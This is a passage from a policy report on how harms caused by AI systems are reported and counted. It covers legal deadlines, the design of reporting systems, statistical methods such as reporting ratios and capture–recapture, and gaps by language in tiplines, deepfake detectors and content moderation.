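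The duty in Article 55 has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems.

The Take It Down Act is separate from NCMEC's removal service of the same name. Since 19 May 2026, it has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. It covers AI-made images as well as real ones. Platforms took an average of 2.6 days (about 62 hours) to act on NCMEC's notices in 2025, so many would have to act faster to meet the deadline. The Act applies mainly to services where users share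 content publicly, and its requirements for a chatbot that makes an image in a private conversation are less clear.

None of these deadlines would apply to the mother's report, because her son never took the tablet. Yet near misses are far more common than harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

### Learning from incidents or punishing them

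Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They identified seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made.

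A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. A system meant to help an industry learn needs people to admit their own mistakes, so it usually promises confidentiality and avoids penalties. Holding companies accountable instead requires names, investigations and sanctions. Few systems do both, because the threat of a fine discourages people from admitting mistakes.

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from reports. It is run by NASA rather than the aviation regulator, and has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA removes identifying details from the reports and, with some exceptions, the regulator can't use them to punish anyone. US railways copied the model, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers may be more like the railways, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

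Compulsory reporting can change companies' behaviour if the rules are tight. Wei and Heim cite research finding that identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% under US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the authorities. But some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches were 13.1% lower in states that closed this loophole.

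These findings support making reports of serious AI harm to a regulator compulsory, and having a separate voluntary channel for near misses, run by an organisation that can't issue fines. People making reports shouldn't have to work out which one they need. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a model for this, because it takes reports of incidents ranging from pollution to railway accidents and forwards each one to the right agency. US cybersecurity, by contrast, has at least 45 federal reporting requirements spread across 22 agencies.

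The service the user deals with directly also needs a way to take reports. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported problems with products, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. A parent who is told the wrong dose by a pharmacy's app will probably complain to the pharmacy.

### Many weak reports, one fault

Dai and colleagues propose a way to learn from many similar reports, which they call "aggregated individual reporting". People affected by one particular system report their experiences, an organisation combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity.

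Two older US systems show what analyzing reports together adds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the bank concerned, which must reply. This can help the person who complained. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law prompted by the complaints as a whole, even though academics have found troubling patterns in them. The vaccine system, VAERS, is designed to detect patterns. Early case reports suggested that COVID-19 vaccines might cause heart inflammation in patients generally. Later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the increased risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that sorting the reports by age and sex from the start could have revealed this sooner.

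Dai and colleagues give a similar example, in which a hospital's AI software for writing up doctors' appointments tends to make mistakes when a patient must take medicine on a schedule. Each doctor might correct one note and move on, but a hospital that collected the corrections could warn its staff and show the pattern to the software company.

What happens to a report depends partly on who runs the reporting system. A developer has the full records and can change its model, but it can also ignore an awkward finding. An outside group can publish the finding but can't fix the model. In a Mozilla project, volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. The project found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible and that people in non-English-speaking countries were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether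 the study had led to any change. Outside projects also tend to run out of money, and several have closed.

### A reporting ratio of 4

Suppose a charity receives 1,000 reports about one chatbot, of which 40 concern self-harm. It also receives 10,000 reports about other chatbots, of which 100 concern self-harm. The reporting ratio compares the two shares:

(40 / 1,000) / (100 / 10,000) = 4% / 1% = 4

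Self-harm makes up four times as large a share of reports about this chatbot as it does of other reports. Drug-safety teams use the same calculation to look for side effects. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.8 to 5.7. With a tenth as many reports in every group, the ratio would still be 4, but the interval would run from 1.3 to 12.5.

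Publicity could produce a ratio of 4, so the ratio doesn't show that the chatbot is four times as dangerous. If a newspaper reports a suicide linked to the chatbot, users may report old conversations they would otherwise have ignored. Without the article, the charity might have received 970 reports, 10 of them about self-harm, which is close to the 1% for other chatbots. Thirty extra reports about self-harm would raise the ratio to 4.

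A different mix of users can have the same effect. Suppose self-harm accounts for 6.4% of teenagers' reports and 0.4% of adults' reports, whichever chatbot they use. If teenagers send 60% of the reports about this chatbot and 10% of the reports about the others, the overall shares are 4% and 1%. That is a ratio of 4, but the ratio within each age group is 1. The chatbot may still need better protection for teenagers, but these figures give no evidence that it is worse for them than the others are.

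Unrelated complaints can change the share of reports that concern a particular harm. If a chatbot had 4,000 reports, 40 of them about self-harm, and the developer fixed a billing error behind 3,000 of the others, the same 40 reports would rise from 1% of the total to 4%.

The charity should therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate. It can check whether the rise began before the newspaper article, compare users of the same age, and see whether the model version changed around the time of the rise. It should also read the 40 reports, since they may describe several problems. The developer can also divide the number of reports by the number of conversations, which an outsider rarely knows. The best check is to put the same self-harm questions to this chatbot and its rivals and have clinicians judge the answers without knowing which chatbot produced them.

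### Testing whether one group suffers more

A similar comparison can show whether a fault affects some users more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. If Hindi speakers make up 4% of a chatbot's users but send 10% of the reports about wrong doses, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5.

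Some groups may simply report more readily. If a group sends at most *b* times as many reports per harmful event as users in general, then:

relative risk ≥ over-representation / *b*

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If Hindi speakers report at most 25% more readily than average, *b* is 1.25 and their risk is at least 2.5 / 1.25 = 2 times the average. If they might report 2.5 times as readily, the whole difference could come from reporting habits. The team can't work out *b* from the reports alone, so it has to estimate it some other way, perhaps by asking a random sample of users what went wrong and whether they reported it.

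The team will want to check the figures as reports arrive, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps to that rate only if the team checks the data once. With ten checks as the data accumulates, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which remain valid however often someone checks.

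One of their two tests uses e-values, which work like a series of bets. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that each new report will come from a Hindi speaker, at odds that would give it no advantage if Hindi speakers were not over-represented. If they are not, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check every day and investigate when the stake reaches 20. If it tests 200 groups at once, it can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by waiting until a group's stake reaches 4,000.

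Dai and colleagues tested their methods on real data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions. The methods found groups that earlier research had shown to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data used in that research. A chatbot would be harder because an outside organisation may not know what share of the chatbot's users speak Hindi. If the assumed 4% is out of date and the real share has grown to 10%, Hindi speakers are no longer over-represented in the reports.

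Under-reporting can hide a real difference in risk between groups. Suppose Hindi speakers make up 4% of users and send 4% of reports, but are half as likely as the average user to report a harmful answer. Their risk is then twice the average, and a test based on their share of reports would miss it.

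## What the reports miss by language, region and type of harm

To find out how many harms go unreported, a team needs a second record of harm to compare with its own reports.

### What a tipline caught in 2019

The best example of such a comparison uses Checkpoint, the tipline from India's 2019 election. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* compared four months of its submissions with the messages in more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about politics.

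Of the items that people shared more than 100 times in these groups, the tipline received 67% of the images but only 23% of the texts, perhaps partly because retyped rumours are harder to match. The tipline still covered a larger share of popular texts than Indian fact-checkers' published work, which covered only 12 of 119 popular text claims (10%).

About half of the images that appeared in both the groups and the tipline appeared in the groups first, but among the most-shared tenth, around 80% reached the tipline first.

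The public groups were an incomplete record too. People sent the tipline 23,597 distinct images, counting near-copies as one, and only 25% of them matched anything in the public groups that the researchers monitored. The rest may have come from family chats, small groups or other public groups. Nobody knows how much of the harmful material in private chats reached neither the tipline nor the monitored groups.

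A simple calculation shows how much popularity helps. Suppose each person who sees a harmful item has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that at least one person reports a flaw is 1% if it affects one person, 18% if it affects 20, 63% if it affects 100 and almost 100% if it affects 1,000. If the flaw behind the mother's report gives wrong doses to 1,000 Hindi-speaking parents, somebody will almost certainly report it. If it affects 20 parents who speak a smaller language, there is an 82% chance that nobody will, although the danger to each child is the same.

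### Estimating what nobody reported

Outsiders can't collect private chatbot conversations the way researchers collected messages from public groups, but they can compare two reporting channels using a method called capture–recapture. Biologists use it to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a charity has recorded 400 distinct harms and a network of hospitals has recorded 300, with 60 on both lists. The charity caught 60 of the hospitals' 300, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of all harms, its 400 are a fifth of the total:

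estimated total = (400 × 300) / 60 = 2,000

Together the two channels saw 400 + 300 − 60 = 640 harms. The other 1,360, or 68%, reached neither.

This calculation assumes the channels are independent, so a harm on one list is no more likely than any other harm to be on the second. In practice, both channels probably receive reports of the same prominent harms and miss the same obscure ones. The invented figures below produce the same lists.

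| Harms | Real total | Charity's list | Hospitals' list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 500 | 200 | 140 | 56 |
| Obscure | 8,000 | 200 | 160 | 4 |
| All | 8,500 | 400 | 300 | 60 |

The estimate is still 2,000, but the real total is 8,500. When two channels miss the same kinds of cases, capture–recapture overstates their coverage.

The estimate can also be too high. If one channel serves mainly Hindi speakers and the other mainly English speakers, few harms will appear on both lists, which inflates the estimate. Poor matching has the same effect. If staff missed half of the 60 matches between the lists, the estimate would double to 4,000.

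A team can reduce these errors by making a separate estimate for each language and type of harm. That would give the right answer for both rows of the table, but the second estimate would be based on only four harms reported through both channels, so chance alone could put it anywhere from about 3,000 to 29,000. The method also leaves out any harm that could not have reached either channel, such as a wrong dose that no one recognised as wrong.

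### Small losses multiply

A report can disappear at any stage between the chatbot's answer and the reviewer's decision. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong doses in English and 1,000 in Hindi, with these illustrative results:

| Stage | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| The user learns that the dose is wrong | 30% | 20% |
| The user finds a channel | 10% | 5% |
| The user finishes the form | 80% | 60% |
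| A reviewer understands the report | 90% | 70% |
| Useful reports per 1,000 wrong doses | 22 | 4 |

Hindi speakers do at most twice as badly as English speakers at any single stage, but the channel ends up with about five times as many useful reports in English as in Hindi. A manager who looked at each stage separately might not think any of the differences were serious.

### Indian languages on the tiplines

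The 2019 tipline's mix of languages did not match India's. Of the 2,536 different messages that contained checkable claims, 47% were in Hindi, 35% in English and 6% in Malayalam, and about 2% each were in Marathi, Telugu and Tamil. In India's 2011 census, nearly 7% of people gave Telugu as their mother tongue and about 3% gave Malayalam, so Telugu was under-represented and Malayalam over-represented.

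This is probably partly because Proto, which ran the tipline, advertised it mostly in Hindi and English. The researchers' counting method may explain more of it, because they looked for claims only in groups of at least five differently worded messages. They would not have counted a rumour that arrived in four Tamil versions.

The gap is bigger in the 2021 data. That year's elections took place in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry, where the main languages are Assamese, Malayalam, Tamil and Bengali. Shahi and Hale analysed every language with at least 100 fact-checked text claims, but only English, Hindi and Telugu had that many. They suggest that there were too few fact-checkers for regional languages and that people may not have known they could send claims in them.

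Even the Telugu claims came from a small group of people. In Telugu, 61 users sent 110 claims, while in English 237 users sent 271. Limiting each user to one claim per language, as a channel might do to control spam, would have removed 45% of the Telugu claims but only 13% of the English ones.

People who wrote in Telugu also waited about a day longer than those who wrote in English, perhaps partly because their messages were longer, averaging 179 words compared with 131.

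Shahi and Hale's figures give little support for the idea that Telugu claims did worse than English or Hindi ones. Telugu claims that reached a fact-checker were more likely to be rated true, false or partly false. Shahi and Hale put "inconclusive", "out of scope" and "please send more" into a single category, which covers 57% of the Telugu claims (63 of 110), 64% of the English and 74% of the Hindi. They also write that most Telugu claims were inconclusive, which would require at least 56 of those 63 to be inconclusive.

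Counts of reports by language also don't show which people switch between languages. Nine users sent claims in both English and Telugu. If a channel works badly in Telugu, bilingual users can report in English, but users who don't know English may give up, so the reports received would come mostly from people who can use English.

### Languages and faces that detection tools don't know

Fact-checkers who receive a suspicious recording often rely on software to determine whether AI made it. Wojciak and anlen describe cases involving Khmer, Libyan Arabic and Bolivian Spanish in which the tools were less accurate because their training data lacked the language or dialect, according to experts from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. The Bolivian case shows that a label such as "supports Spanish" can mislead, because a tool may be less accurate on a phone call in La Paz than on a newsreader in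 Madrid.

Newer audio tools are moving towards methods that work equally well in every language. That would help, but the force's experts did not always know the local language well enough to spot the tools' mistakes. A recording can therefore be in a language that both the tools and the experts handle poorly.

Skin color and the kind of recording can also affect how well detection tools work. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak describe a video of a Ghanaian politician that tools struggled with because he had darker skin and the file was heavily compressed. Experts who examined the data behind popular detectors found mostly white faces, and said the tools were more likely to label videos of people who weren't white as fake. Tools also had trouble with a recording of a walkie-talkie conversation from the Sudanese civil war, because radio speech is often at frequencies that developers had not included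 in training.

These cases don't show how much worse the tools perform in each language, but a channel could measure that by running every tool on 100 genuine and 100 fake recordings in each language it serves. If a tool flags 5 of the genuine recordings in English and 30 in Khmer, staff shouldn't use the same threshold for both languages.

### Reports that cross borders

About 16 million CyberTipline reports in 2025, or 77%, involved users outside the United States. NCMEC's case-management tool for police works in English, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Arabic, Hindi and Thai, so an officer in Indonesia or Bangladesh has to use it in a second language. Many officers can, but it probably slows them down. The chats attached to a report may be in yet another language.

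Victims have a wider choice of languages than the police. Take It Down, the removal service for images of under-18s, was available in 36 languages at the end of 2025. A teenager in Croatia can ask for help in Croatian, but the police there can't use the case tool in that language.

The 77% figure is a poor guide to where abuse happens. US companies must report to the CyberTipline, while foreign companies can choose to. Just over 300 companies sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the reports. If a child's abuser uses a local app whose owner never registered, the case may not appear at all. A country can have a low figure because its children are safer or because they use different apps.

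### One reviewer for Maltese

The EU makes the largest platforms publish how many moderators they have for each of its official languages. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the numbers for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. They range from 3,045 for Spanish to none for Irish, with one for Maltese and three each for Estonian and Latvian. The table compares some of these numbers with the number of Facebook users in the main country where people speak the language.

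| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users in the main country | Reviewers per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak | 69 | 3.3 million | 21 |
| German | 635 | 32.9 million | 19 |
| Bulgarian | 60 | 4.5 million | 13 |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 9 |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 6 |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 5 |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 3 |

The ratios are rough, because the reviewers also handle Instagram and some languages are spoken in several countries. Small languages don't always have fewer reviewers per user, as Slovak has over three times as many as Polish. But a very small team can't cover the whole week, which the ratio doesn't show. A week has 21 eight-hour shifts, and three Latvian reviewers who each work five can cover only 15.

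Meta has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material such as nudity, which they can judge without knowing the language of the post. But a reviewer has to understand the language to spot a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer.

Meta also publishes how often it restores posts that its software removed. The rate was 24.7% for Maltese, 18.5% for German and 6.4% for Estonian. A low rate could mean few mistakes or few successful appeals, because Meta can restore a post only if someone notices the error. The rate also leaves out every harmful post that the software failed to remove, so these figures don't show that the software works best in Estonian.

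TikTok had no moderators for Maltese or Irish in the first half of 2024, and six for Estonian, according to Euronews (2024). It claimed to cover at least one official language of every EU country, which can be true because English is an official language in both Malta and Ireland. INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, found limited capacity for smaller languages at all four companies it compared in 2024 and 2025.

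Some very widely spoken languages are also short of moderators relative to their number of posts. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had, on average, 55% as many moderators as English for the same volume of posts on YouTube, and 7.5% as many on X. About 16 million X users in the EU, or 14%, had no moderator for their national language, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*. The data cover 2023 to 2024, and the researchers note that English may itself have too few moderators.

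Meta has cut its EU moderation staff by nearly a quarter since March 2026, so its smallest teams may now be even smaller. Most platforms publish moderator counts only for EU languages, so there is usually no figure for Hindi to compare. The rule requiring these counts applies to online platforms, but the Commission has classed ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI may not have to publish them even for an EU language such as Latvian.

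### Incidents that never make the news

AI incident databases rely mostly on news stories. If an AI system tells someone in a village in Bihar to take the wrong dose of a medicine, the case enters a database only if a journalist reports it and a database editor finds the article and can read it. Incidents are therefore more likely to be recorded in countries with many technology reporters who write in English.

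The size of that advantage is hard to estimate. If a database held 500 incidents from the United States and 20 from India, the difference could come from press coverage, how many people use AI, or how often it harms them. Dividing by the number of users would adjust only for the second of these.

Comparing several databases by capture–recapture wouldn't solve the problem either. The databases draw on much of the same news coverage, so they miss many of the same incidents, and the estimated total would be too low. Hospital records or calls to a poison-control centre would make a better second list because neither depends on journalists.

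The design of a reporting system can add to the imbalance. Longpre and colleagues consulted mostly North American and European experts about FLARE-AI's form, so they may not have heard about difficulties people have elsewhere.

### Harms without a reporter

Some types of harm produce few reports in any language. A parent who believes a chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine dose has no reason to complain. Neither does a user who enjoys a chatbot's flattery while it talks him into a bad investment. A job applicant whom an employer's AI system unfairly rejects never sees its output and may not know that AI was involved.

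Before the REPORT Act, ranking harms by the number of reports would have put child sex trafficking much too low. NCMEC had warned for years that traffickers were openly using the internet to find children. The number of reports more than quadrupled after the Act made reporting compulsory, and NCMEC now believes it is starting to see a more realistic picture.

A fall in reports is equally hard to interpret. Drecksler (2026), who writes an e-commerce newsletter, says that every major category of user report on Facebook fell by at least 10% in the first half of 2026, while reports of child sexual exploitation on Instagram rose by about 22%. The drop on Facebook could mean that the platform became safer or that its users stopped reporting harm.

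### Remedies and what they cost

Before spending money on a language, a team should check whether a low number of reports in that language could be due to chance. Suppose a chatbot receives an average of five reports a month per 100,000 users. A million Tamil-speaking users should then send about 50. If they send four, either the chatbot is unusually safe in Tamil or most reports are missing. But 20,000 users who speak a smaller language should send only one report a month on average, so there is a 37% chance of getting none in any given month.

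| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Low for each report | Good for everyday text, weaker for dialect and context | People who never report |
| Reserved reviewer time | Some delay for other reports | One simulation | Languages with no reports |
| Active testing | Test questions and native-speaking experts | Direct for the questions asked | Problems nobody thought to test |
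| Local partners | Salaries, training and secure access to reports | Observations from tiplines | Places with no suitable partner |
| Voice notes and messaging | Transcription, and more reports to sort | Tipline use, with little direct comparison | Harms people don't notice |

Active testing is the only one of these methods that doesn't depend on someone filing a report. A team could ask a chatbot 200 questions about children's medicines in each of 20 languages, which gives 4,000 answers. Experts spending a minute on each would need about 67 hours. Software could first compare the doses with a pharmacist-approved list. If it flagged 5% of the answers, experts could check those 200 in less than three and a half hours. They could also check a random sample of the others in case the software had missed something.

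The questions should come from people who use the language every day. Translating an English list into Tamil would test Tamil grammar but leave out the brands, home remedies and measuring spoons that Tamil-speaking parents ask about. anlen and Wojciak similarly recommend that outside teams from different regions and cultures test detection tools.

Reserving reviewer time for particular languages takes little time from the main queue if the team is flexible. A team with 90 reviewer hours a day could set aside 5% for languages whose reports would otherwise always rank too low for review, which is enough for 18 reports at 15 minutes each. If only ten arrive, reviewers can spend the remaining time on the main queue. In the simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, adding variety to the ranking reduced efficiency only a little, though they varied the types of risk and did not include languages.

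Local partners cost more, but they know the dialect, can judge the context and may already have people's trust. Each of the Indian tiplines in 2021 seemed to have its own audience, so a new national channel may reach fewer Telugu speakers than a Telugu organisation that people already message. Shahi and Hale recommend passing claims between organisations that work in different languages, and telling users which languages each one accepts.

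Messaging apps make reporting easier for people who already use them every day. A voice note suits someone who can describe a problem aloud but finds it hard to write. A recording can identify the speaker, so staff should delete it once they have checked the transcript. The case for voice notes is mostly common sense so far. Research on language gaps often misses the people it would help most. For example, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a US advocacy group, surveyed 562 frequent social media users online for its work on Tamil, Kiswahili, Quechua and Maghrebi Arabic.

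A new channel should start with translation and a small reserve of reviewer time, because it can have both within weeks. It should then test AI outputs in languages that produce fewer reports than their number of users would suggest, and pay for partners first where the tests find serious errors. It should not advertise in a new language until someone can answer the people who respond.

### What translation can and can't do

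Language models now translate everyday writing in major languages well enough for a reviewer to see that a report concerns a child, a medicine and a number of milligrams. They also handle much of the informal writing that older tools mistranslated. In the 2021 study, Google Translate was given *Kya Maharashtra lockdown huwa hai*, which is Hindi in Latin letters for "Is there a lockdown in Maharashtra?", and returned "Is Maharashtra Lokhadun?" A current model should translate the question correctly.

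Languages with less training data remain harder to handle. The Center for Democracy & Technology counts Tamil among them, although it has tens of millions of speakers. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that more data alone wouldn't be enough, because developers designed language models, and the steps that prepare text for them, around English. Tamil word endings carry a lot of meaning. *Kodukkalaam* means "may give" and *kodukkakkoodaadhu* means "must not give", so software that mishandles the ending could reverse a medical instruction.

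A fluent translation can also change how serious a post seems. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* compared reactions to Mandarin posts and their English translations, and found that English-speaking reviewers judged the harm differently from native speakers. Better translation software may narrow that difference, but a threat that relies on a local insult or a recent event can still look harmless when translated fluently.

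Doses raise a similar problem. If a chatbot tells a parent in Hindi to give *ek chammach* of syrup, "one spoon" is a correct translation. But a teaspoon holds 5 ml and a tablespoon 15 ml, so a parent who uses a tablespoon could give the child three times the intended dose. A reviewer needs to know what families in that area use to measure medicine and how strong the syrup they buy is.

Reviewers should therefore see the original next to the translation, with every number and unit highlighted. A native speaker should check a random sample of reports in each language, including rejected ones, and any report about immediate danger that is unclear in translation. A Hindi-speaking pharmacist might need two minutes to check the mother's report.
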